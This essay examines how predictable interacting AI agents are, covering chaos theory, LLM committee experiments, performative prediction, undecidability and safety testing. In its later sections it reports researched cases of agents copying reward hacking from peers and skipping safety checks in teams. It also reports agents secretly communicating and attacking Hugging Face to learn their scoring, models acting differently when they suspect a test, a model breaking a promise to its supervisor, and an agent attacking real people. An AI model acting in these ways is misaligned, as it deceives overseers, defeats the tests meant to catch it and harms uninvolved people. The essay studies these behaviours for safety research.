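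The thresholds for chaos therefore don't transfer to deployed agents, and experiments with interacting language models are better evidence of how those agents behave. But the mechanism in the road example can occur without multiplicative weights. Many agents respond to the same signal, their responses change the signal, and a strong enough response overshoots.

### Could a system of agents have a strict limit?

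The chaos in the road example is ordinary chaos. With 300 travellers, small errors grew by an average of about 30 per cent a day over the first 23 days. At that rate, making the first day's count ten times more accurate would extend the forecast by eight or nine days. A strict limit, which no gain in accuracy could extend, would require a structure like that of turbulence. There would have to be many levels, each faster than the one above, and a disturbance at the lowest level that nobody could remove. The following argument about whether agents meet these conditions is based on reasoning, not measurement.

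The physical limits on prediction don't literally apply to software agents. The limit in turbulence comes from a sum with infinitely many levels, but software has a smallest time step and a finite number of states. Someone who controlled all the agents, the computers and the marketplace could copy everything bit by bit, fix the random numbers and the timing of messages, and rerun the market exactly. The initial error would be zero, which is impossible for air or a pinball. In such a closed system, a forecast could fail only because of missing knowledge or too little computing power.

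Real markets, however, are open to outside events. The agents respond to customers, broken-down lorries and messages whose order of arrival may depend on microseconds of network delay. No copy of the software contains these inputs in advance, so disturbances keep entering at the shortest timescales, as thermal noise does in air.

Even with a finite number of levels, better data could then extend forecasts very little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the slowest process in the cardboard market takes 30 days, each faster process takes half as long as the one above it, and an error takes as long to pass through a level as the process at that level takes. About 41 halvings separate 30 days from a microsecond, and the times for all the levels add up to just under 60 days. An analyst who already tracked every process down to those lasting about two days could forecast 58 days ahead, and tracking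 everything down to the microsecond would add less than two days.

The assumption that errors pass through every level is doubtful. Eddies of neighbouring sizes always push on each other, but a supplier that fixes its prices for three months shields its customers from much of what happens within a day. If a market has only two or three levels, a better comparison is Lorenz's two-level toy atmosphere, in which fast processes hardly matter once errors have outgrown them. Errors in a market can also skip levels, as when a few seconds of wild prices bankrupt a firm. An experimenter could test the assumption by running pairs of nearly identical simulated markets, first with agents that act once a day, then once an hour, then once a minute, and measuring how much sooner the pairs diverge each time.

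## What do experiments with interacting language models show?

In principle, researchers can rerun a closed group of software agents exactly, which they can't do with the atmosphere. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after scoring every possible next token. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a token other than the highest-scoring one, and at temperature 0 it never does. The same model should then give the same reply whenever it receives the same text, so a closed group of such agents should repeat a conversation word for word.

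In practice, repeated runs often differ. One cause is that computers round numbers at each step, so the order of additions can affect the result. In a common 16-bit format, (2,048 + 1) + 1 gives 2,048, because the format has no number between 2,048 and 2,050, but 2,048 + (1 + 1) gives 2,050. The order in which a graphics processor adds numbers can depend on how many other requests it is handling. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) cites work in which such effects led a model to produce different outputs.

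The company that hosts a model may also replace it or change the software that runs it. Deployed agents respond to outside inputs such as customers' messages. A firm can record these inputs and replay them later to find out what went wrong. But if it changes one agent's behaviour in the replay, the customers' recorded messages are still replies to what the original agent wrote.

### Committees that drift apart

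In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) removed these sources of noise to see whether any instability remained. Committees of five agents discussed a policy question for 20 rounds and then chose one of three options. The 12 questions covered immigration, health, income, climate, speech and AI governance. In each round, every agent read up to 15 earlier arguments, wrote a new one and divided its support among the options.

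In the first set of experiments, all five agents ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on a single graphics processor with all randomness switched off. Exact reruns produced identical transcripts. The researchers prepared 20 versions of each question: the original, ten rewordings and nine versions that differed only in formatting. They checked by hand that every version kept the same facts, numbers and options. Committees that received different versions still diverged on nearly all the questions and often reached different decisions.

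The wording still affected the agents' judgments when they judged the question once, without discussion, though the effect was often smaller. Discussion usually magnified a sensitivity that the model already had.

To measure the drift, Shimao and colleagues averaged the five agents' support for each option in each committee. If one committee splits its support 50/30/20 and another splits it 40/40/20, the distance between them is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14. The divergence D(t) is the average distance over all pairs of committees in round t. If D(t) grows exponentially, its logarithm rises in a straight line. The slope of that line between rounds 3 and 20 is the growth rate per round, a rough counterpart of the Lyapunov exponent. Dividing ln 2 by the slope gives the doubling time.

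In the second set of experiments, the committees used commercial models through their providers' services, at temperature 0. The researchers changed nothing between runs this time, but the runs still differed. The table shows the results for one health question, with about 20 runs of each design.

| Committee | Growth rate per round | Doubling time | Growth from round 3 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, no roles | 0.0221 | 31 rounds | 1.5-fold |
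| Same model, assigned roles | 0.0541 | 13 rounds | 2.5-fold |
| Different models, no roles | 0.0947 | 7 rounds | 5.0-fold |
| Different models, assigned roles | 0.0519 | 13 rounds | 2.4-fold |

The doubling time of 31 rounds is an extrapolation, since the runs lasted only 20 rounds. Variety among the agents has no simple effect on stability. Assigning roles, such as a chair or an advocate for welfare, made committees of identical models less stable but committees of different models more stable.

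When the agents saw only the last 3 arguments instead of 15, the growth rate fell on all four questions that the researchers tested. Differences therefore seem to grow partly because agents keep reacting to old arguments. The designer of a committee can reduce this growth by shortening the agents' memory, whereas a weather forecaster can't change how fast errors grow in the atmosphere.

Shimao and colleagues stress that their growth rates are practical measures of instability and do not prove chaos in the mathematical sense. They also did not sort the rewordings by size, so the results don't show whether a smaller change would have delayed the divergence between committees. If the growth were exponential at 0.0947 per round, making the initial difference ten times smaller would extend the forecast horizon by about 24 rounds.

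### From one changed token to the final vote

Small differences between two runs of a language model may not grow exponentially. Jaca and colleagues slightly altered the numbers that represent a prompt inside a small reasoning model, then compared its output with that of an unaltered run. In about nine cases out of ten, the two runs began with identical tokens, and the internal difference between them sometimes shrank. Once one token differed, the texts quickly diverged. Jaca and colleagues regard this sensitivity as a sign of chaos. Because an exponential curve fits such jumps poorly, they also counted the tokens before the first difference.

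In a committee whose agents exchange only text, a disturbance too small to change a token never reaches the other agents. But rounding noise can change the choice of any token. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it changes one token in 10,000. A rerun would then reproduce a single 500-token reply about 95 per cent of the time, but a whole discussion of a hundred such replies less than 1 per cent of the time.

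In *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) study what happens after a token changes. They replayed a committee's discussion of health financing up to a chosen token, nudged the model's internal state once, and checked whether the next ten tokens changed. The text changed in 604 of 5,120 attempts (about 12 per cent) where the two top-scoring tokens had nearly equal scores, and in none of 2,560 attempts where the top token was far ahead. Someone who can see the scores can therefore tell in advance where a discussion could easily change.

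The researchers let 15 of the changed discussions continue to the end. The later text differed in all 15, but the change affected the committee's preferences or decision in only 4, including 3 in which it affected the final decision. A forecast of the vote may therefore still be right even though a forecast of the exact transcript fails at the first changed token.

The researchers selected the cases and used some very large nudges, so three in 15 is not an estimate of how often this happens. They also didn't compare committees with single agents, so the study doesn't show that committees magnify such changes more than a single model does.

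*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026), a review of about 200 papers, reports that researchers have measured the separation of nearly identical runs, but that nobody has measured the Lyapunov exponent for text generation. Without that exponent, nobody can use the horizon formula to calculate how far ahead an agent's output is predictable. Farid also points out that a model's text only gets longer, so the model never returns to an earlier state. Lorenz's argument for sensitive dependence therefore doesn't apply directly, because it relied on a system returning close to an earlier state.

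### When larger groups are easier to predict

In some settings, adding agents makes the outcome more certain. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) studies a game in which randomly paired agents each choose one of two words and score points if their choices match. The agents remember their last few encounters, and the whole group nearly always ends up using the same word.

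In small groups, a few chance matches at the start can decide which word wins. As the group grows, one word wins more often, and above a critical size it wins every time. When agents running OpenAI's GPT-4o chose between one pair of words, the same word won 63, 72, 98 and 100 per cent of the time in successively larger groups. The critical size ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. For large groups, Flint and colleagues simulated agents from a table of each model's response probabilities, because running so many live models would have been impractical.

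This is the opposite of the result in random games, where adding players made stable learning rarer. The main difference is probably that these agents all gain by agreeing, whereas the players in those games had unrelated or opposed interests.

A single agent's first choice was a poor predictor of the word its group settled on. When the words were "her" and "his", agents based on four different models had nearly identical initial preferences, but groups using two of the models settled on "her" and groups using the other two settled on "his". Predicting this requires knowing how each model responds to every possible memory of past encounters. Flint and colleagues could measure those responses, so the obstacle to prediction in this case was missing knowledge.

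Opinions may follow similar rules. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports that an agent's chance of adopting an opinion depends on the opinion's current support in the group. The same type of S-shaped curve fitted this relationship in groups of 20 to 500 agents. As groups got larger, the pull of the majority stayed about the same or grew slightly.

### How cheating spreads

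Bad behaviour can also spread in a regular way. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The agents had instructions not to write code just to satisfy that test, and to report a problem they couldn't solve as specified. Seven per cent of the agents that worked alone cheated.

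Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first of two problems, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the round after the planted agent first cheated to 30 per cent three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

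In another experiment, Vaid varied how many teammates' cheats appeared in a shared record with the label "accepted":

| Model | No cheats in view | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

With such figures, an analyst could estimate how many agents will cheat without knowing which ones, much as epidemiologists estimate the number of infections. She could also estimate the effect of a countermeasure, such as having honest agents post warnings. When they did so in the networks, 12 per cent of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30 per cent without warnings. Vaid set a prediction interval for each hypothesis before running each experiment, so counting how many results fell within their intervals would directly test how predictable the spread is.

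But the figures hold only for particular models and tasks. On the networks' second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat by a teammate in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. The 44 per cent figure would not have predicted either result.

Vaid concludes that testing agents in isolation misses this kind of misbehaviour, which is true when the agent sees only its task. But in many of these experiments, a single agent read a staged record of its teammates' work, and any tester could do the same without running a whole team. Even without a record of earlier cheats, 30 of 68 single agents cheated after reading one added sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted.

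### Teams that check less than one agent would

Staging a record only works if the tester knows what to put in it. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, instead ran whole teams, each with one manager and eight programmers, and compared them with single agents based on the same model. In one task, they had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No program could do both, because treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Catching the required 27 of the 28 cases among 100 test patients would therefore cost at least $1,445 per patient.

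With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. With Sonnet 4.6, another Anthropic model, the gap was about 1 point. The order reversed on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that an operator can't forecast a team's behaviour from tests of single agents. A team's good result on one task also doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

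They traced much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their own parts of the program, so they tested the whole less often, found fewer of its harmful errors and were less likely to fix those they did find. Averaged over the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher once the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours. The AI model that labelled the behaviours from transcripts knew each run's result, which may have biased it, although it had to support every label with a quotation. The same behaviours explained much less of the gap in the news task.

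Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably close the gap. Teams did best when one agent was responsible for the safety of the whole program and the manager wrote down the safety requirements first. In the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to the level of single agents.

Testing the team's members separately did not predict how they would behave together. About 30 runs of the whole team, for each combination of team design and model, were enough to reveal the difference. A firm could run the same kind of test on its own team before deploying it, but not on its rivals' agents.

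### Could tests of single agents have revealed the Hugging Face attack?

In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating tens of thousands of agents on hacking tasks. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluation group METR, reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other found a way to exchange messages. Around 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to find out how the evaluation scored their work. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls it "an absolutely wild incident".

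Tests of single agents could have revealed some of the contributing factors. Many of the agents had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they started looking for ways to cheat. A tester could give one agent an impossible task and see whether it does the same. She could also show it a staged message board where other agents plan an attack, as Vaid did with records of cheating, and see whether it joins in.

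Other factors appear only when many agents run at once. The agents discovered each other because they all downloaded software from the same internal store, where each could see traces of the others' activity. An agent running alone would have found no traces. According to METR, the agents as a group also reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Testing one agent doesn't measure what a group can do or whether its members will take such risks for each other.

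The evaluation was supposed to test each agent separately. To foresee what happened, its designers would have needed to doubt that separation and rehearse with many agents and a deliberately open channel between them. Such a rehearsal could probably have shown that agents would use the channel to cheat together. It is much less clear that it would have shown they would attack Hugging Face, because the attack grew out of one of several projects the agents started after finding each other.

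## What if the agents react to the forecast or the test?

Suppliers and purchasing agents can read a price forecast and act on it, whereas air doesn't react to a weather forecast. The forecaster then becomes part of the system she is trying to predict, which can limit what she can forecast even if her data are perfect.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern illustrated the problem in 1928 with a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes takes a train from London to Dover, where he can escape to the Continent, and his enemy Professor Moriarty follows him. The train stops at Canterbury on the way. If Holmes expects Moriarty to go on to Dover, he should get off at Canterbury. But if Moriarty expects that, he will get off there too, so Holmes should stay on the train, and so on. Morgenstern argued that no amount of knowledge could end this chain of reasoning.

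He and the mathematician John von Neumann later found a solution, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). They put a value on each outcome and calculated that Moriarty should go on to Dover with a probability of 60 per cent, and Holmes should get off at Canterbury with the same probability. Moriarty then catches Holmes 48 per cent of the time. Either man could publish his odds without helping the other, because the other could not do better by changing his plan. A public forecast of these probabilities therefore does not defeat itself, unlike a public forecast of where Holmes will get off.

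### When a published forecast can still come true

Suppose, with invented numbers, that cardboard costs €600 a tonne. The analyst at the furniture company correctly works out that it will cost €690 next month if she keeps her forecast to herself. If she publishes a forecast of rising prices, other buyers order early, which reduces next month's demand:

next month's price = 690 − 0.5 × (forecast − 600).

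If she publishes 690, the price turns out to be 645. If she publishes 645, it turns out to be 667.50. But if she publishes 660, the price is 690 − 30 = 660, and her forecast comes true. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point.

In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a fixed point, a forecast that is still correct after people react to it, exists under fairly mild conditions. The price has to stay within some bounds, and the reaction has to be continuous, so that a small change in the forecast never makes the price jump. Suppose the price always ends up between 400 and 900. A forecast of 400 can't be too high and a forecast of 900 can't be too low, so if the analyst moves the forecast from 400 to 900, her error must be zero somewhere along the way. Herbert Simon made the same argument that year about election polls, which may lead some voters to back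 the expected winner and others the underdog.

To find the fixed point, the analyst has to know how strongly other buyers react. Trial and error may not find it. If the 0.5 in the formula were 1.5, the fixed point would be 636. If she first published a forecast of 690 and then used each resulting price as her next forecast, the first three prices would be 555, 757.50 and about 454, each further from 636 than the last. This is still a practical limit, because better knowledge of the buyers would remove it.

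Yes-or-no forecasts can fail more thoroughly, because both answers can become false once the agents read them. Suppose supplier B will run out of cardboard if all fifty of the furniture maker's agents order from it, and won't if they stay away. If the analyst tells the agents that B will run out, they stay away and it doesn't. If she tells them that it won't, they all order and it does. This limit is intrinsic because it holds however much she knows. But it is narrow, because she can still forecast correctly if she keeps the answer from the agents, and she knows exactly what will happen after each announcement.

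Forecasting a probability can solve this problem, as it did for Holmes, but only if the agents differ. Suppose B has a 60 per cent chance of running out if all fifty agents order from it and a 10 per cent chance if none do, with the chance rising evenly in between. If all the agents run on the same model and stay away once the published chance reaches 30 per cent, no published figure is right. They all order if the figure is below 30, which makes the real chance 60 per cent, and none order otherwise, which makes it 10 per cent. But if the agents' cut-offs are spread evenly from 1 to 50 per cent, publishing 30 per cent keeps 30 agents away. The other 20 order, and the real chance is 10 + 50 × 20/50 = 30 per cent. Agents that respond in the same way can therefore make an accurate public forecast impossible in a market where more varied agents would have allowed one.

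### Patterns that break when someone uses them

An unpublished forecast can still change behaviour if somebody bases a policy on it. Robert Lucas made this point, now called the Lucas critique, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). In past data, unemployment had often been low when inflation was high. But if a government raises inflation to reduce unemployment, workers and firms come to expect inflation and build it into wages and prices, and the pattern breaks down.

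The furniture company could make the same mistake. Suppose its records show that suppliers' pricing agents usually offered a 5 per cent discount when a buyer threatened to leave. The company instructs all fifty agents to make this threat in every negotiation. The suppliers soon notice and rewrite their agents' instructions to stop the discount. The records were accurate, but they came from a period when such threats were rare, and more records from that period would not have helped. Lucas's remedy was to model people's goals and constraints, which a new policy is less likely to change than their habits. With AI agents, an analyst could also test the new tactic on the suppliers' agents, if the suppliers gave her access. She would still have to guess whether and how the suppliers would change the instructions afterwards.

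Machine learning has a general theory of such cases. Juan Perdomo and colleagues, in *Performative Prediction* (2020), call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, if a bank charges higher interest to borrowers with a high predicted risk, the interest makes them more likely to default. The data then come from a distribution D(θ) that depends on θ, the settings of the predictive model in use, rather than from a fixed distribution as in ordinary machine learning. A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces, so retraining it on those data would not change it. The forecast of 660 was stable in this sense. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the distribution changes little enough when the model changes and some other conditions hold.

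*Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) extended the theory to several predictors of the same outcome, such as hedge funds that forecast a price and then trade on their forecasts. Each fund bases its forecast on a weighted set of economic indicators, and its influence on the price might correspond to its capital. The more weight the funds give an indicator, the more their trading weakens its link to the price. After each round, every fund shifts weight towards the indicators that would have reduced its error.

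For any given set of influences, the funds settle on stable predictions if they learn slowly enough and some technical conditions hold. But Piliouras and Yu also proved that with two indicators and a shared learning rate, however low, the learning becomes chaotic once the funds' combined influence passes some threshold. A single very large fund or many small ones together can pass it.

In their simulated example, the weight p on the first indicator changes each round to

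p / (p + (1 − p) × e^(α × (p − 0.7))), with α = 20 × η × (1 + L),

where η is the learning rate and L is the combined influence. With η = 0.05 and L = 14, α is 15, and this is exactly the equation for 300 travellers choosing between two roads. From a start of 20 per cent, the weight goes to 99.8, 84, 39, 98 and 47 per cent. The irregular course persisted when Piliouras and Yu let the funds learn from noisy samples.

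The stability condition from the road example implies that, at this learning rate, the weight settles at 70 per cent only if the combined influence stays below about 8.5. If a fund with an influence of 1 tested its method alone in this market, the weight would settle, but with fourteen such funds it never would. The chaos theorem shows that a market can become harder to predict because more firms are trying to predict it. This effect is separate from the way a good forecast stops working once traders act on it. As with the roads, the theorem doesn't establish that a typical course is chaotic.

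### Agents that do the opposite

An older argument from computer science shows that no program can correctly forecast what every agent will do. Suppose a program could read any agent's code and always correctly forecast whether the agent will place an order. A programmer could then build an agent that runs this program on its own code and does the opposite of the forecast. The forecast for that agent would be wrong, which contradicts the assumption that the program is always correct.

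Alan Turing used similar reasoning in 1936 to prove that some questions about programs are undecidable, meaning that no program can answer them correctly in every case. The best-known example is whether a given program will eventually stop, which is called the halting problem. Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1953 to every question about what a program computes, except questions that have the same answer for all programs.

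Whether an agent will ever exceed its budget is undecidable in general. For any program X, we can build an agent that runs X and then, if X stops, places an order larger than its budget. This agent overspends exactly when X stops, so a method that could identify every agent that will overspend would also solve the halting problem, which no method can do.

The outcome of learning in a game can also be undecidable. In *No-Regret Learning in Games Is Turing Complete* (2022), Gabriel Andrade, Rafael Frongillo and Georgios Piliouras proved that players who follow the learning rule from the rock-paper-scissors example can simulate any computer if the game is suitably designed. So no general method can determine whether the players' strategies will ever reach a given region, such as the neighbourhood of an equilibrium. Unlike the unpredictability of ordinary chaos, this limit remains even if the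 analyst knows the starting point exactly.

In *Dual Computational Horizons*, Ganguly (2025) combines undecidability with the horizon formula to argue that an agent in a chaotic environment cannot, in general, compute how far ahead its own forecasts are reliable. The agent would have to check that its errors stay within the tolerance from every starting state and for every length of time, a task he relates to the halting problem. He only sketches the proof, and it concerns arbitrary environments, so it doesn't show that the horizon is uncomputable in any particular one. Kehlet and Logg, for example, worked out how long a solution to Lorenz's three equations stays reliable at a given precision.

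The same gap between all cases and a given case weakens most attempts to apply undecidability to AI agents. The theorems establish that every general method fails for some programs, but the furniture maker's agents may not be among them, and a programmer can often choose a design that is easy to check. For example, if the payment system has a budget cap, a short proof can show that the agents can't overspend, and Rice's theorem doesn't prevent anyone from finding it.

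The theorems also put no limit on how long the agent runs. It may be undecidable whether an agent will ever overspend, but an analyst with its code, inputs and random numbers can determine whether it will overspend in its next billion steps by running a copy for that many steps. This may take as much computing as the agent itself uses, and for some programs there is no much faster way. The answer may also come too late to be a forecast. But these limits are practical, and a faster computer reduces the delay.

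Real computers also have limited memory, which makes even the halting problem solvable for them in principle. A closed machine with n bits of memory has 2^n possible states, so if it runs for more than 2^n steps, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. This is little practical help, because 300 bits have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe. Such questions are answerable in principle but impractical to answer, like the 30-day forecast that would require a billionfold improvement in data.

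Time limits also restrict the contrary agent. If it has to decide within a minute and the forecast takes an hour to compute, it can't look up the forecast and contradict it. That requires a forecast that is ready in time and that the agent can see. The problem is then the same as with supplier B, and the forecaster can solve it by keeping the forecast to herself.

### Agents that notice the test

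A forecast is easier to keep secret from an agent than a test, because the agent has to take part in the test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models before release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening. The technical report behind that article, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), describes some of the changes as faster than expected. In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation in 96 per cent of runs, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026).

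Suppose a safety tester runs an agent 1,000 times and never sees it misbehave. If the runs are representative of real use, she can be 95 per cent confident that the agent misbehaves in fewer than about 0.3 per cent of cases. But suppose the agent suspects a test in 960 of the runs, and always behaves well when it does. Then only the other 40 runs are evidence of how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and the upper limit rises to about 7 per cent. She would need about 25,000 runs to get back to 0.3 per cent, and even then the runs in which the agent suspected nothing might not resemble real use.

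This is a worst case, because an agent may think it is in a test and still behave as usual. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) distinguishes evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test, from evaluation invariance, which means behaving the same way whether or not the model believes it is in one. The 96 per cent figure would be harmless if the model were invariant. When Anthropic examined its models' internal activity during audits, it linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic published almost nothing about whether these choices made the models look better or worse, or by how much.

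A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut, as described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent after peralice added a line saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour. With the same change, the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The result comes from a single, rather artificial task and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

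Models do not always behave better in tests, however. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how OpenAI's agents handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six models studied did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose shifted the results substantially in opposite directions. To correct her results, a tester therefore needs to know what the agent thinks she is looking for, and can't just assume that it always behaves better under observation.

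An experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI, described in 钛媒体's *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026), supports this explanation. The researchers trained two copies of a late version of OpenAI's o3 model on invented documents. The first copy's documents described an automated grader that rewarded finishing the task, even by lying, and the second copy's described one that rewarded honesty. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to edit a certain file, although the task required editing it. The first copy broke its promise in 87 per cent of cases and the second in 9 per cent. Someone who tested only the second copy would have badly underestimated how often the model breaks such a promise when it is trained to expect a different grader.

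Agents can also mistake real use for a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines a July 2026 incident in which Anthropic's Mythos 5, during one of AISI's hacking tests, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In reconstructions of the incident, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. So what a model writes about being in a test doesn't reliably explain why it acts as it does.

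How far testers can solve this problem depends on how realistic they can make their tests. A software agent knows its surroundings only through its inputs, so it can't distinguish a test from real use if the inputs are the same. AISI built a tool that imitates the work of a coding agent inside an AI company. Models using it considered much less often that they might be in a test than they did in Petri, an existing testing tool from Anthropic. This suggests that the limit is practical and that better tests can reduce it. But models are also getting better at noticing tests. In June 2026, Chow reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models had gone within months from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones. Realism is also hardest to achieve when testing whether an agent would do serious damage, which is where it matters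 most, because opportunities to do such damage are rare in ordinary work and can themselves make an agent suspicious.

### What past behaviour can rule out

Even an agent that behaved the same way in tests and in use would meet new situations after release. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculated how much an observer can infer about an agent's decisions in a new setting from its past behaviour alone. Their paper, *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

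Bellot and colleagues make assumptions that make prediction easier for the observer. They assume that the agent has an internal model of how the world works, that it always makes the best decision for a known goal according to that model, and that the model correctly predicts the effects of the agent's decisions in the familiar setting. But many different internal models can fit everything the observer has seen and still lead to different decisions elsewhere. Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable in a new setting if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if she can rule out all but one.

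In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B, whose success also depends on the patient's blood pressure. The new patients will all take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. In the old data, 40 per cent of patients were at this level anyway. Among them, treatment A always worked and treatment B worked half the time.

That seems to favour A, but the data don't show how the other 60 per cent of patients would respond at the new blood pressure. At one extreme, a treatment would fail for all of them, and at the other it would work for all of them. The AI system may therefore believe any success rate within these ranges:

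- for treatment A, between 40 and 100 per cent;
- for treatment B, between 20 and 80 per cent.

The ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. The system's own estimate of A's advantage could be anywhere from −40 to +80 percentage points.

If 90 per cent of the old patients had already been at the new blood pressure, with the same results for each treatment, the range would be 90 to 100 per cent for A and 45 to 55 per cent for B. The observer could then be certain that the system would choose A. How predictable the agent is depends largely on how much of the new setting already occurred in the old one. Bellot and colleagues also proved that observations from several settings narrow the ranges. But if the agent learns only that something about certain variables has changed, and the observer doesn't know how it interprets this, she can't rule out any decision.

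These limits apply to inference from one kind of evidence. No amount of further data from the old setting would remove them, but other kinds of evidence might. An observer who could read the agent's internal model would not need to infer it from behaviour, and one who could run the agent in the new setting could watch what it did. The furniture company can test its agents on a change that it knows about in advance, such as a different payment system, but not on changes that its rivals will make only after they have seen the agents at work.

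## What can be forecast when the course of events cannot?

An analyst who can't predict what her rivals' agents will do on a given day may still be able to forecast how often supplies will run short or how the average price will change. Similarly, climate scientists can't say whether it will rain in Hamburg on 3 July 2060, but they can estimate how much warmer an average July will be if carbon dioxide keeps rising.

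### Two kinds of predictability

In *Climatic Predictability*, Lorenz (1975) called these predictions of the first and second kind. A prediction of the first kind follows events in order from the present to some later time. A prediction of the second kind compares long-run statistics under different conditions. His example was a doubling of carbon dioxide, and the prediction does not cover whether that doubling will happen. Lorenz applied both terms to the climate, but later works such as *Weather, Climate and the Nature of Predictability* use "first kind" for any forecast of a later state from the present one, including tomorrow's weather.

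A system's long-run averages can be predictable even when its daily course is not. In the road example with 300 travellers, small errors soon ruin a forecast of the daily traffic, but the average share on the wide road approaches its equilibrium of 70 per cent. Suppose the city improves the narrow road, cutting the journey time there from 0.7 to 0.45 minutes per traveller. The wide road's equilibrium share falls to 0.45/(0.3 + 0.45), or 60 per cent, and its average share moves to that level, although the daily traffic still never settles.

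This works only if the system has a single set of long-run statistics. Lorenz called such systems transitive. An intransitive system has two or more possible climates, and which one prevails may depend on chance. Small groups of language models that settle on either "her" or "his" behave like this, so we learn little about the other groups by watching one for longer. Lorenz also described systems that stay in one regime for a long time and then switch, as the Earth may switch between ice ages and warm periods. A calm year of trading could be a sample from only one such regime.

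He concluded that the easier the first kind of prediction is, the harder the second becomes. Slowly changing conditions such as sea temperatures make next year partly predictable, but they also make any single year unrepresentative of the long run. Similarly, if suppliers fix their prices for three months, a two-month trial may be a good guide to the following month but a poor one to the long-run average.

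### How an ensemble produces probabilities

Palmer (2006), in *Predictability of Weather and Climate*, argues that weather and climate forecasts should fundamentally be probabilistic. In an ensemble forecast, the probability of an event is the share of runs in which it occurs. If a town exceeds 40 °C in 15 of 50 runs, the forecast probability is 30 per cent. The furniture company's analyst could run her simulated market 50 times, varying the opening prices and her guesses about the rivals' instructions, and count the runs in which supplier B closes.

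A single outcome can't show whether 30 per cent was right. Over many forecasts, one can check their calibration, which means that events with a forecast probability of 30 per cent happen about 30 per cent of the time. But someone who always announces the long-run frequency is also well calibrated, and nearly useless. Forecasters therefore also use scores that reward telling one case from another. The Brier score is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If the true chance is 30 per cent, the expected score is

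0.3 × (1 − p)² + 0.7 × p² = 0.21 + (p − 0.3)².

The best choice is p = 0.3, so exaggerating or playing safe doesn't pay.

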